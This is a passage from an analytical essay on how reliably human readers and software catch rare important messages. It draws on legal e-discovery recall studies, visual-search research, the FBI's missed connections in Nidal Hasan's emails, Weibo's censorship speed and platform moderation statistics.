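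In announcing the 2020 audit, DOJ OIG said that the Bureau of Prisons had no way to confirm that staff had monitored communications in full. The auditors recommended that the telephone system alert managers to any call that staff had not heard to the end, and that the email system stop releasing high-risk inmates' messages automatically. The bureau agreed to both recommendations.

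## How many important messages does a reader catch?

To measure what reviewers notice, researchers first need to know which messages matter, and they usually have to find out by having other people read them.

Most of the measurements come from American lawsuits and merger investigations, in which a party has to hand over every document that fits the other side's request. Lawyers call these documents responsive. Courts can sanction a party that misses them, and reviewing a large collection can cost millions of dollars, so lawyers have had good reason to test their readers.

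### Lawyers who searched by keyword

The best-known result is about searching rather than reading. It comes from *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), which reports the train-accident experiment that the Webster Commission later described. Two defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals turned these into keyword searches of just under 40,000 documents and sent the results to the lawyers, who graded them and could ask for more. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75 percent of the relevant documents.

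The researchers then drew random samples from parts of the database where they expected to find many missed documents. The lawyers judged these documents without knowing they were samples. Across the 40 requests used for the measurement, recall averaged 20 percent and ranged from 3 to 79 percent. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers did not count relevant documents in the unsampled parts of the database.

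The lawyers' confidence is understandable, because on average 79 percent of the documents they received were relevant, and they couldn't see what was missing. When they ran five of the searches themselves, their average recall was 15 percent, compared with 11 percent for the paralegals, a difference that could be due to chance. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) cites a 2009 experiment in which searchers were even more overconfident. Most thought they had found 51 to 60 percent of the relevant documents, but average recall was 7 percent.

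Neither result means that people miss four in five of the important messages they read. The 1985 study measured how well people guess the words that other people have used. Nobody went through the 40,000 documents page by page, and the lawyers' judgement of each document they did read counted as correct by definition. Salton (1986) thought that better weighting of the search terms might have improved the study's search results.

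### Two teams read the same 5,000 documents

The classic study of exhaustive reading is *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010). When the telephone company Verizon bought its rival MCI, the US Department of Justice demanded documents about the deal. In about four months, 225 lawyers reviewed 1.6 million items at a cost of $13.6 million, or $8.50 per item. About two years later, two teams of five professional reviewers, all experienced in the subject, each read the same random sample of 5,000 documents without knowing the lawyers' decisions.

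The original lawyers had marked 488 of the 5,000 documents as responsive. Team A marked 49 percent of those 488 as responsive, and Team B marked 54 percent. Each team also marked as responsive about a thousand documents that the original lawyers had rejected.

The two teams agreed on 70 percent of the documents. Team A marked 24 percent of the sample as responsive and Team B marked 29 percent. Even if both had chosen at random at those rates, they would have agreed on about 61 percent, mostly by rejecting the same documents. The overlap between their selections is more revealing. Of the 2,067 documents that at least one team marked as responsive, both teams marked 580, or 28 percent.

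Low overlap doesn't show who was right. A senior Verizon lawyer who co-wrote the study settled the 1,487 disagreements between the teams. Grossman and Cormack treated his decisions, and those on which the teams agreed, as correct. They calculated that Team A had found 77 percent of the responsive documents and Team B 84 percent. By the same standard, the original review had found 216 of 955, or 23 percent.

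The teams' recall was therefore about 50 percent or about 80 percent, depending on whose decisions count as correct. The higher figures overstate their recall, because any document that both teams missed counts as correctly rejected. The figure of 23 percent probably makes the original lawyers look worse than they were, since they may have read the request more narrowly two years earlier. Roitblat and colleagues doubted that anyone could say with confidence which documents were truly relevant.

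Other studies of agreement have had similar results. Barnett and Godjevac, consultants at the software company Autonomy, compared seven groups of reviewers on one set of documents and found low agreement and no clearly superior team. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) collects studies in which overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 16 to 35 percent. A state archivist who judged the same records at two different times was much more consistent, but his judgments still overlapped by only 60 to 81 percent.

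### Obvious misses in the Enron emails

Disagreement would be less worrying if it involved only borderline documents. Grossman and Cormack tested whether it did, using data from a 2009 exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The exercise used mock legal requests and 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. For each request, law students or professional reviewers judged a sample of about 7,000 documents. Teams testing search software could appeal against these judgements, and a senior lawyer made the final decision. Grossman and Cormack then estimated how well the readers would have done on the whole collection and compared their results with those of two of the software teams.

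| Subject of the request | Readers | Readers' recall | Readers' precision | Recall with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" commodity deals | Law students | 76% | 5% | 78% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | Law students | 80% | 27% | 67% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 25% | 13% | 87% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | Professionals | 37% | 26% | 76% |
| Football and gambling on it | Professionals | 79% | 89% | 76% |
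| Average | | 59% | 32% | 77% |

The difference in average recall could be due to chance, but the software teams' average precision of 85 percent was too far above the human reviewers' for chance to explain. The comparison favours software somewhat, because the researchers chose the two of eleven teams they thought most likely to beat human reviewers, and Cormack had worked on one of those two. That choice doesn't affect the variation among the human readers. Professionals caught about four in five of the emails about football but only one in four of the documents about financial forecasts. A single figure for human recall, such as the 75 percent in the Webster Commission's summary, hides this variation.

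Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 documents that professional reviewers had rejected but that a software team and the senior lawyer considered responsive. They judged that 65 percent of the rejections were plain errors. For example, a reviewer looking for documents about shredding rejected an email in which an employee mentioned shredding until 11 a.m. Another rejected email asked a colleague for $80 in fantasy football dues. A further 31 percent were errors of interpretation, such as rejecting an automatic warning that a mailbox was nearly full, which the senior lawyer counted as about deleting documents. The other 4 percent were open to debate.

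The researchers sorted these errors themselves and already knew the senior lawyer's answer, so they may have underestimated how often people could reasonably disagree. But the error on the shredding email is hard to explain as a disagreement, because the reviewer didn't need to know a code or anything about the sender to understand it. The reviewer most likely overlooked the word or pressed the wrong key.

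### Reviewers against language models

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of human reviewers and a generative AI tool on the same 45,004 documents from an opioid manufacturer's archive. To be responsive, a document had to show someone obeying, breaking or recklessly ignoring the federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so reviewers could not judge by topic alone. An expert who had not seen either set of results read a random sample of 1,000 documents and marked 73 as responsive.

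Keeling co-wrote the study and summarises it in *Results Are In*, on the website of the company that makes the tool. The AI workflow found 88 percent of the responsive documents (64 of 73) and took 18 hours of a lawyer's time. The human workflow found 64 percent (47 of 73) and took 24 people 1,123 hours. Precision was low for both, at 29 percent for the AI and 39 percent for the people. Because the sample contained only 73 responsive documents, the human team's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 52 to 75 percent.

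The human team also had software that chose their reading order. Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and found that the software had put 97 percent of the responsive documents into the pile for human review. This was not difficult, since the pile held three-quarters of the collection, but it shows that nearly all the losses came afterwards. The reviewers rejected 34 percent of the documents that the expert considered responsive. When Cormack and Grossman applied the same reviewers' decisions to the AI's selections, the AI's recall fell from 88 to about 60 percent.

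They conclude that the two tools perform about equally well when the task is the same. That is a fair criticism of the headline, which compared the AI's unfiltered choices with choices that people had filtered. But the human readers still lowered recall whichever tool had selected the documents. Some of their supposed misses may reflect a different understanding of the rules. The expert rejected 61 percent of the documents they had marked as responsive, so they were not simply more cautious than he was.

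The expert later reviewed again 151 documents that he had rejected and the AI had flagged, with the AI's reasons in front of him, and changed ten of them to responsive. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, points out that the expert had therefore missed documents too, at least 10 of 83 responsive ones, or 12 percent. That figure assumes the AI's reasons were good, but automation bias could have led him to accept an argument that was only plausible. Nobody asked him to reconsider the documents he had marked as responsive.

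The human team did not know how many responsive documents it was missing. Its own quality check put the share it had found at 100 percent, but according to Cameron, the check could not detect responsive documents that a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected. Like the lawyers in 1985, the team judged the whole process after measuring only part of it.

Other recent comparisons are less informative about how much people miss. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026), lawyers at the same firm tested the same AI tool on 1,600 documents from a client's past case and reported 84 percent recall and 85 percent precision. They apparently used the human reviewers' decisions as the standard. If so, the figures measure how closely the tool matched those reviewers, including their mistakes. *Better Bill GPT* (2025) compared language models with junior lawyers, experienced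 lawyers and billing staff at checking legal invoices. It treats AI's ability to match the human reviewers as settled, and puts the cost at a few cents per invoice instead of $4.27. But checking an invoice means comparing each line with known billing rules, which is a much better-defined task than noticing an unexpected message.

### Tired readers and rare targets

Psychologists have studied lapses of attention since at least 1948, when Norman Mackworth published experiments on people watching for rare signals. His subjects watched a pointer step around a blank dial and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour than at the start. Later researchers called this decline the vigilance decrement.

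Unlike the double jump, which was over in a moment, a letter stays on the reader's desk. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for X-ray images, which stay in view until the radiologist moves on. A reader who realises that her attention has lapsed can reread the page, but often she won't realise it, and a quota gives her a reason not to reread.

A second line of research is about rare targets. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images for an object miss it more often when it seldom appears. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained searchers can miss 40 percent or more of targets that appear in 10 percent of images or fewer. Later experiments found the same effect. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looking for two targets at once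 missed the rarer one more often and took longer to find it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* used several targets and found that performance improved step by step as a target became more common.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets more often. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10 or 50 percent of the time and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. If they are right, the effect should carry over to reading, because readers' minds also wander often. But mind wandering should make people miss common and rare targets alike, so it doesn't easily explain the experiments with two targets at once. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled experiments on another possible cause,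 a change in how much evidence people need before they report a target. A reader who has passed 5,000 harmless letters may need stronger evidence to flag the next one.

The effect has been difficult to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had been right, but it also raised the number of false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered known targets through the task and gave feedback after each. This reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often a person's particular target had appeared among the known ones. Eye tracking showed that people had learned to look for the features of those targets but did not inspect more of each image. A prison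 that planted test letters about drugs might therefore make its staff better at noticing drugs but no better at noticing an escape plan. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward also diminished the effect.

It is uncertain how far these visual-search findings apply to reading. Someone searching an image knows roughly what the target looks like. An examiner scanning letters for the names of ships has a similar task, and probably a similar weakness. But the wartime examiner who thought it odd to dip steel drills in acid had to understand a sentence and compare it with what she knew, which visual-search experiments don't test.

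Grossman and Cormack suspected that rarity affects document reviewers too. Their readers judged a sample with a higher proportion of relevant documents than the full Enron collection, and the researchers thought boredom and fatigue might have made recall even lower on the full collection. They cited the visual-search research but did not test the idea. About one document in ten was responsive in the Verizon sample, and about one in fourteen in the opioid sample. Mail searched for spies or plots may contain one important message in tens of thousands, so recall there is probably lower than in legal review. Messages that stand out more than legal documents do, such as open threats, would be an exception.

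### Twenty messages in a million

Suppose a reader goes through one million messages, 20 of which matter. The reader catches 80 percent of the important messages, near the top of the range in the legal studies, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Messages | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Harmless | 999,980 | 1% | about 10,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | about 10,016 |

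The reader catches 16 of the 20 important messages but also raises 10,000 false flags. Precision is therefore 16 divided by 10,016, or about 0.16 percent, with 625 false flags for every true one. If an investigator needs ten minutes to dismiss each false flag, dismissing them all will take about 1,670 hours, or nearly a year of full-time work.

Better recall would hardly change the precision. A reader who caught all 20 important messages but still wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would have a precision of 0.2 percent. Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.1 percent would help more, raising precision to 1.6 percent with the original recall. The easiest way for a reader to cut false flags is to flag fewer messages, but this also means missing more of the important ones.

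A false-flag rate of 1 percent is optimistic by the standards of legal review. The figures from the opioid study imply that human review wrongly selected about 8 percent of the documents that the expert considered harmless. At that rate, a million messages would produce around 80,000 false flags. The comparison is rough, because "responsive" was a broad and difficult category, and a reader looking for murder plots would presumably flag fewer messages.

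If a second reader with the same skill checks the 10,016 flagged messages, and the two readers' errors are independent, the second will pass on about 13 true flags and 100 false ones. Precision rises from 0.16 percent to about 11 percent, and recall falls from 80 percent to 64 percent. In practice the errors won't be fully independent, since a harmless message that looks suspicious to one person will often look suspicious to another. So the second reader would probably remove fewer false flags than this, but also lose fewer true ones.

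As with the FBI's unheard recordings, a random sample would probably not reveal the misses. A manager who reread 1,000 of the roughly 990,000 rejected messages would have about a 1 in 250 chance of finding any of the four that were missed. The opioid study could measure recall with 1,000 documents only because 73 of them were responsive.

### Would trained specialists do better?

These results may not apply to censors, intelligence analysts or prison staff, since none of the studies tested them. Most of the readers were students, temporary reviewers or laboratory volunteers. A specialist who has followed one suspect for months, as the San Diego agent had followed al-Aulaqi, knows things that a legal reviewer can't learn from a page of instructions.

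Some evidence supports this view. The archivist agreed with his own earlier judgements far more often than separate reviewers agree with each other. In a study that Grossman and Cormack describe, the judgements of professional search experts overlapped by 42 to 49 percent, among the highest figures reported for different people. The expert in the opioid study found up to 88 percent of the responsive documents, compared with 64 percent for the team, though his own judgements largely determined which documents counted as responsive.

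Training alone seems to help less. The professional reviewers of the Enron emails had lower recall on two of their three requests than the law students did on either of theirs, although the requests were different and may have been harder. Radiologists and airport baggage screeners are trained to look for rare targets and do so every working day, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for screeners.

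The Enron errors give a rough idea of how much a better briefing could help. On the request about destroying documents, the professionals missed 63 percent of what they should have found. Of the misses the researchers examined, 35 percent were errors of interpretation. If a better briefing had prevented all of these, and if the examined misses were typical, recall would have risen from 37 to about 59 percent. The reviewers would still have missed about four in ten, mostly through plain errors like the one about shredding.

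So the objection is probably right about messages that are hard to interpret and much weaker for messages that a tired person skips over.

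## Why can a message be read and its importance still be missed?

Two specialists read Nidal Hasan's emails for the FBI in San Diego. They picked out his first message to Anwar al-Aulaqi, and one of them, an agent, connected it with the second. Over the next five months they read sixteen more messages between the two men but connected none of them with the first two. The FBI office in Washington that was responsible for finding out whether Hasan was dangerous never saw those sixteen.

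### A four-hour answer after 140 days

On January 7, 2009, the San Diego agent sent Washington a lead, the FBI's term for a request that another office look into something. It set out Hasan's first two messages and his probable identity. The agent marked it "routine", since neither message hinted at imminent violence, and "discretionary", which left Washington free to decide what, if anything, to do. The Webster Commission considered this reasonable under the rules of the time.

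The Washington supervisor first read the lead on February 25, 49 days later. His office had been dealing with threats to Barack Obama's inauguration, but the Commission did not accept this as an excuse for taking so long to read and assign one document. The supervisor gave the lead to an investigator on loan from the Defense Department and left a paper copy on his chair. The FBI had no written deadline for routine leads, but staff customarily finished them within 90 days. The investigator first read this one on the ninetieth day, May 27, and later could not remember why he had waited.

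The investigator then took four hours to check records and reach a conclusion. The Senate Homeland Security Committee, which held its own inquiry into the attack, said his home agency deals mainly with waste and fraud, such as in military purchasing. He confirmed that Hasan was an Army doctor and obtained about 65 pages of personnel records, in which a superior had written that Hasan's research on Islam and military service had "extraordinary potential to inform national policy and military strategy". The Army had promoted Hasan to major ten days earlier. The investigator concluded that Hasan was writing to al-Aulaqi for his research, and the supervisor agreed.

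This conclusion was defensible given only two messages and that file, but the file was misleading. Records at the hospital where Hasan worked, which the investigator could not see, showed that his program directors ranked him in the bottom quarter and had put him on probation.

An interview might have exposed the problem. The investigator and his supervisor decided against one because they feared it would reveal that the FBI was reading al-Aulaqi's mail and thought it could damage Hasan's career. The Commission found the first reason unconvincing, since agents often interview people under a pretext. An agent could, for example, have asked Hasan to give a guest lecture on his research.

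### Sixteen messages that nobody put together

While the lead was pending in Washington, the San Diego reviewers kept reading Hasan's correspondence as it came in. Nearly all of it was in English, so translation did not delay them.

| Date in 2009 | Message | How San Diego marked it | The lead in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 16 and 18 | Hasan defends Hamas rocket attacks on Israel | Not of interest | Unread |
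| February 16 | Hasan asks twice for other ways to donate to al-Aulaqi's website, then invites him to award a $5,000 essay prize | Only the prize message of interest | Unread |
| February 19 and 22 | Al-Aulaqi replies twice, and Hasan answers with offers of help and details of his career | Not of interest | Unread |
| February 28 to March 7 | Hasan sends a survey, a news link, an offer to pay website fees and his contact details | Survey not of interest, the rest of interest or possible foreign intelligence | Assigned but unread |
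| May 25 | Hasan praises al-Aulaqi as a man who fights for God | Not of interest | Assigned but unread |
| May 31 | Hasan argues that suicide bombing can be permissible | "Needs Review", then not of interest | Closed |
| June 16 | Hasan asks about a lecture that warned against befriending Jews and Christians | Not of interest | Closed |

The reviewers marked three of the later messages a "Product of Interest", the same label they had given the first one. But the label applied to a single message, and the screen did not show that they had already sent a lead about its author.

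Hasan's email of February 22 is the clearest example. In January, San Diego had been unsure whether the writer was the Army officer of the same name. In this email, Hasan gave al-Aulaqi his telephone number and said that he had joined the military at 17 and was finishing a fellowship in psychiatry. These details answered San Diego's question three days before anyone in Washington opened the lead. But to someone studying al-Aulaqi, the email was a letter from an admirer who wanted help finding a wife, and the analyst who read it marked it not of interest.

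### Reading in order of arrival

Between Hasan's first message and his last, the two reviewers read nearly 8,000 documents. Eighteen of them, about one in 440, belonged to this exchange. They arrived on average once every seven working days, but not evenly. Hasan wrote nothing for eleven weeks after March 7, and the reviewers probably read more than 3,000 other documents in that time.

The FBI trained its reviewers to classify each document as soon as they had read it, although the software had a box for undecided cases. This is efficient when messages are unrelated, but it works badly when a message's meaning depends on another that arrived six weeks ago or has not arrived yet. The agent had already seen this happen with Hasan's question about Iran.

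When the San Diego office sent the lead, the database had no tool for linking related emails. The agent relied on memory and notes, and the analyst kept a spreadsheet, but neither wrote down Hasan's name or address. An upgrade in February let users save addresses to follow, but this helps only with people a reviewer has already decided to follow.

Hasan was not the investigators' target, so they did not follow him. The agent described finding other suspicious people as a "fringe benefit" of investigating al-Aulaqi, and once the lead had gone out, he considered Hasan to be Washington's responsibility. This focus on al-Aulaqi probably also affected how he read the messages. He thought the offers of money concerned only the upkeep of al-Aulaqi's website. He dismissed the message about suicide bombing because Hasan seemed to be reporting another man's opinion, although Hasan had added that the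 logic "seems to make sense to me".

A search by participant would have brought up the whole exchange, which is about 3,000 words long and would take an average reader about 15 minutes. But in the Commission's tests, searches took 20 seconds or longer and sometimes failed, and one agent said the delays discouraged people from searching. The reviewers would also have had to do the same search and reading for everyone else they had reported to other offices.

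### Each office assumed the other had looked

The Washington investigator did not run that search because he did not know the database existed. More than half the members of one counterterrorism squad in San Diego had not heard of it before the attack either. The investigator instead searched the FBI's case files for Hasan's email address, assuming that San Diego would have put any important later messages there, and found only the lead. When his supervisor asked whether he had checked all the FBI's databases, he said he had.

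A search that day would have returned fourteen more messages. Winter (2012), the Commission's deputy chair, told Congress in *Lessons from Fort Hood* that these could have undermined the theory that Hasan was only doing research.

Washington replied that it had reviewed FBI databases and that Hasan's messages were "to date, unanswered". Al-Aulaqi had answered twice, and the San Diego reviewers had read both answers, but they apparently did not notice the mistake. They took Washington's reply to mean that it had searched the email database, so they did not search it themselves.

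The San Diego agent was unhappy with the reply. Two colleagues also thought it inadequate, and one found it so strange that he suspected Hasan was an informant for the Washington office. The agent knew the supervisor there but did not call him, because he did not want to be "the heavy". Instead, he asked a Defense Department investigator in San Diego to contact the one in Washington, though the two investigators had never met. Washington offered to look again if San Diego had more information or wanted something specific done. By then the San Diego reviewers had received fifteen more messages from the exchange, including the one about suicide bombing, which Hasan had sent twelve days earlier. Nobody connected the messages, and the San Diego office did not pursue the matter.

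No written policy specified which office was responsible for a lead. In practice, the office that received a lead was responsible for it, but Washington treated Hasan as part of San Diego's investigation. The Commission thought the agent should have taken the dispute to his own superiors.

The agent had withheld the intelligence report because of the misread abbreviation. The report could have alerted senior Defense Department officials to Hasan's messages. Washington corrected the error in May but cleared Hasan in the same reply, so San Diego had no reason to reconsider withholding it.

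### How much blame do the reviewers deserve?

The Commission found the "operational and technological context" in which the San Diego reviewers worked unreasonable, but not their actions as reviewers. It recommended no disciplinary action against anyone. It criticized the Washington office more strongly, calling that office's inquiry "belated, incomplete, and rushed", but attributed much of this to workload, poor training and missing rules.

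The Senate inquiry was harsher. Lieberman and Collins (2011), in *A Ticking Time Bomb*, concluded that the FBI and the Defense Department "collectively had sufficient information" to detect that Hasan was becoming a violent extremist. The two senators went further in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's press release, *“Ticking Time Bomb” Fort Hood Massacre Could Have Been Prevented*, which describes the FBI's investigation as "slipshod". FBI officials said they "agreed with much in the report", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senators criticize FBI and Pentagon in Ft. Hood shooting case* (2011).

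Much of the disagreement is over the word "collectively". The Army had the most alarming information about Hasan. Classmates had heard him justify suicide bombing, and he had written three times that Muslim soldiers might kill their comrades. His superiors knew much of this and still gave him good evaluations. These facts make a strong case against the Army, but the San Diego reviewers had no access to them. Lieberman and Collins themselves credited the FBI with picking Hasan out of a mass of other material.

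They also warned that hindsight can hide how ambiguous the evidence looked and what else officials had to do. This is a particular danger with Hasan's messages, which are much more disturbing to a reader who knows about the shooting. emptywheel's blog post *It’s Not Just Whether Nidal Hasan’s Emails Stuck Out* compares two analyses of them. According to one, the first message should have caused more alarm because Hasan asked whether soldiers who kill their comrades are martyrs without first asking whether a Muslim may serve in the US military. According to the other, the messages would not have stood out from the rest of the raw intelligence. Both are plausible, since the reviewers noticed the first message but passed over most of the others.

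The Commission said it could not judge individual decisions without the context of the nearly 20,000 other documents the two men had read by then. That is reasonable, but its finding in the reviewers' favour therefore rests on their working conditions, not on a test of how well they read. A fair test would give experienced reviewers who did not know the case a large sample of al-Aulaqi's mail with Hasan's messages mixed in.

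Some of the criticism does not depend on hindsight. Three people in San Diego thought the Washington inquiry was inadequate in June, five months before the shooting. The analyst marked the message about suicide bombing for a second look when he first read it. On September 24, FBI headquarters sent its offices a list of minimum steps for terrorism inquiries, which included searching the email database, but the list did not take effect until ten days after the shooting. So there is good evidence that the FBI's own staff would have expected more from the Washington inquiry, but much less evidence that ordinary reviewers would have read the later messages differently.

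The same problem appeared again seven weeks later, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who had also been in contact with al-Aulaqi, tried to blow up an American airliner. Emptywheel points out that US intelligence had been intercepting "bits and pieces" about his plans since August. An official said they had not all seemed related at first. It is unclear whether any of them went through San Diego.

It is much less certain that connecting Hasan's messages would have prevented the attack. None of them mentioned a plan, and he bought his pistol six weeks after his last message to al-Aulaqi. The Commission read all 184 surviving emails that he sent or received through his main private account in the two weeks before the attack, and found no warning of violence. The Washington supervisor said afterwards that he would have opened a preliminary investigation if he had seen all the messages to al-Aulaqi.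 An investigator might then have spoken to the instructor and the colleague who had each called Hasan a "ticking time bomb". The Commission declined to guess what the Army or the FBI would have done next.

### What would the remedies have changed?

In February 2010 the FBI modified the database to link certain emails automatically. This was useful but would have done little in Hasan's case, because he sent his first seven messages through the form on al-Aulaqi's website, and the new tool did not link those to the rest of the exchange. The seven included the two messages in the lead, which had made San Diego suspicious. Even a reviewer who had a reason to click the links in a later email would therefore have missed them.

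A second tool let reviewers flag certain communications across all the FBI's investigations. The Commission called it vital. It would have caught some of Hasan's messages if the agent had thought to set it up when he sent the lead.

The FBI abolished discretionary leads in March 2010. The Commission and the staff involved agreed that this alone would have made no difference, because San Diego would have sent a compulsory lead and still let Washington choose what to do. By 2012 the FBI also had written deadlines for leads and a procedure for settling disputes between offices, according to *Statement of Mark F. Giuliano* (2012). The San Diego agent could have used the procedure to pursue his complaint. It is less clear that the deadlines would have helped. If Washington had answered within a week, Hasan would not yet have sent another message, and a search would have found only the two Washington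 already had. A quick check therefore needs to be repeated later, when there is more to find.

The list of minimum steps is the change most likely to have mattered, because it would have led Washington to the fourteen messages. But the Commission worried that investigators might treat the list as complete and do nothing more.

Within weeks of the attack, the FBI also began notifying the Defense Department whenever it opened a terrorism inquiry into someone in the military. This addresses the problem that the Army and the FBI had known different things about Hasan. Its effect on his case would have depended on how the Army responded to the notice, and the Army had kept promoting him.

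The FBI could have avoided relying on anyone's judgement by investigating everyone who contacted al-Aulaqi. But many people wrote to him about ordinary matters such as divorce or fasting during Ramadan. After the attack, the FBI made certain conduct an automatic trigger for an inquiry. The Commission supported this rule given what was known about al-Aulaqi by then, but thought it would have been inconsistent with civil liberties before the attack.

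The Commission also recommended that a separate team look back over large collections like this one, and that managers test samples of the reviewers' decisions. Giuliano told Congress in August 2012 that the FBI was still finalising its rules for such reviews. A second team might have connected Hasan's messages, but it would still have had to decide what they meant. The agent had the full text of the message about suicide bombing and the analyst's request for a second look, and he decided that the message did not matter.

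## What changes when software chooses what people read?

The two San Diego reviewers read every message they received from al-Aulaqi's correspondence. Social networks and chatbots carry far too many messages for people to read them all, so software searches every message and people read only the few it flags. Even reviewers with good judgement can't assess messages the software doesn't flag.

### Word lists, scores and user reports

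The simplest triage software looks for words on a list. This takes little computing power, but it flags harmless uses of a word and misses the word when someone writes it differently. In *The Velocity of Censorship*, Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2013) found that Chinese internet users discussing events in the city of Qidong put punctuation between the two characters of its name, presumably to get past a filter. For images and videos, software can compare a file's digital fingerprint, called a hash, with those of known files, which finds copies of those files but not new material.

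A classifier is software that has learned from examples people have already sorted. It scores each message by how closely it resembles the examples they marked as relevant, so it can flag a threat that contains no word on a keyword list. Someone has to choose an alert threshold, the score above which a person reads the message.

Users can also report messages. They often have information about the sender that software lacks, but they only report messages they see and object to. Two people planning a crime together won't report each other, and when someone talks to a chatbot, nobody else is there to report the conversation.

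### The threshold depends on the staff

Suppose a platform carries a million messages a day, 100 of which matter, and each reader can check 480 flagged messages in an eight-hour day. A classifier might offer these choices:

| Threshold | Flags a day | Important messages flagged | Readers needed | Extra flags per extra important message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 480 | 40 | 1 | – |
| High | 2,400 | 60 | 5 | 96 |
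| Low | 14,400 | 80 | 30 | 600 |
| Very low | 96,000 | 95 | 200 | 5,440 |

A manager with five readers will probably choose 2,400 flags, because that is how many they can read. The threshold then depends on the size of the staff rather than on a judgment about how dangerous a message should be before a person looks at it. Federal prison officials made a similar choice when they shortened their list of key words.

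Lowering the threshold without hiring more readers can reduce the number of important messages that get read. The five readers would face 14,400 flags a day and have time for a sixth of them. If they picked flags at random, they would see about 13 important messages a day instead of 60. If they started with the highest scores, they would read the same 2,400 messages as before. A lower threshold helps only if the institution also hires readers or finds a better way to sort the flags.

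The table also assumes that readers recognise every important message they see. If they recognise 80% of them, the five readers catch 48 a day instead of 60.

### How quickly Weibo deleted posts

Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, deletes posts to comply with government rules. In 2012 it carried about 100 million messages a day. Zhu's team wanted to know how Weibo found forbidden posts so quickly.

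Zhu and colleagues began with 25 Weibo users who often wrote about sensitive subjects. They then added people whom those users had reposted more than five times, if Weibo had also deleted more than five of those people's posts. After 15 days they had 3,567 users. From July 20 to September 8, 2012, their software checked each user's page about once a minute and looked up every post that had disappeared. One error message could mean that the user had deleted the post, but another, "permission denied", appeared only when Weibo had removed it. They used the "permission denied" message to measure censorship.

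Weibo removed 4.5 percent of the group's 2.38 million posts in this way. Almost 30 percent of these removals came within half an hour of posting, and more than 90 percent came within a day. The most common delay was five to ten minutes.

To do this by having people read every post, Weibo would have needed thousands of workers. The researchers assumed that an efficient worker could read 50 posts a minute. Weibo received 70,000 a minute, so it would have needed 1,400 people reading at once, or 4,200 across three eight-hour shifts. That pace allows 1.2 seconds for each post, including any picture. At ten seconds a post, Weibo would have needed about 35,000 people, even if nobody took a day off. The researchers concluded that it must have relied heavily on automation.

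In experiments, Weibo refused some posts outright and published others so that only their author could see them. It held some back for a person to check while telling the author that its servers were synchronising. One test post containing "falun", from the name of a banned religious movement, took more than five hours to appear.

When a censor found a forbidden post, software could apply the decision to many other posts. In 82 percent of cases, the reposts of a censored post disappeared at nearly the same time. Early on July 27, Weibo took five minutes to delete 44 unconnected posts containing the phrase "37 people", a reference to deaths in the Beijing floods. Some of the posts were five days old. One censor could therefore do the work of many, but a mistaken decision would also affect many posts.

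Users with more deletions tended to lose posts faster, so Weibo probably also watched particular users, though the researchers admitted that those users might simply have used the same forbidden words. The researchers' own results show how much watching a list of particular users can help. They saw about 1,500 "permission denied" deletions a day among some 3,500 users. A University of Hong Kong project that followed 300,000 popular users saw no more than 100 a day, though it measured deletions less precisely and may have missed posts that disappeared quickly.

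### Why removal counts don't measure recall

The EU's Digital Services Act now requires online services to publish some of the information that Zhu's team had to work out from outside. As OpenAI explains in the cover letter to its 2025 report, providers must regularly describe how they respond to government orders, user notices and complaints, and how they use automated tools and human moderators. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, publishes a similar report covering moderation, enforcement and complaints.

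Removal figures don't show how much harmful content a company missed. Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content on Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2026, and found more than 97 percent of them before a user reported them, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Unveils New AI Tools To Combat Child Sexual Exploitation Online*. That percentage covers only content that Meta found or users reported. If both had missed another 33 million pieces, Meta would still have reported the same percentage. To estimate recall, the share of all such content that it catches, a company would need people to check a random sample of everything on its service, including material that nobody had flagged.

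### 21 million reports to one clearinghouse

US companies that learn of suspected child sexual abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline, a clearinghouse run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports that year, about 170,000 from the public and the rest from companies.

NCMEC identified a little over 53,000 of 21 million reports, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. Its staff found them through companies' warnings, automatic alerts and manual review. Nobody can read every report closely, so finding a child in danger depends on good sorting by both the company and NCMEC.

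Software removes much of the repetition. Of the 26.3 million videos that companies submitted, only 28 percent were unique. Images of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Once staff have labelled a file, software can recognise later copies, which leaves analysts more time for new material. Each file is checked at least three times before its hash is added to the list that NCMEC shares with companies. The repeated checks make sense because 78 companies had access to the list at the end of 2025, and any of them could repeat an error.

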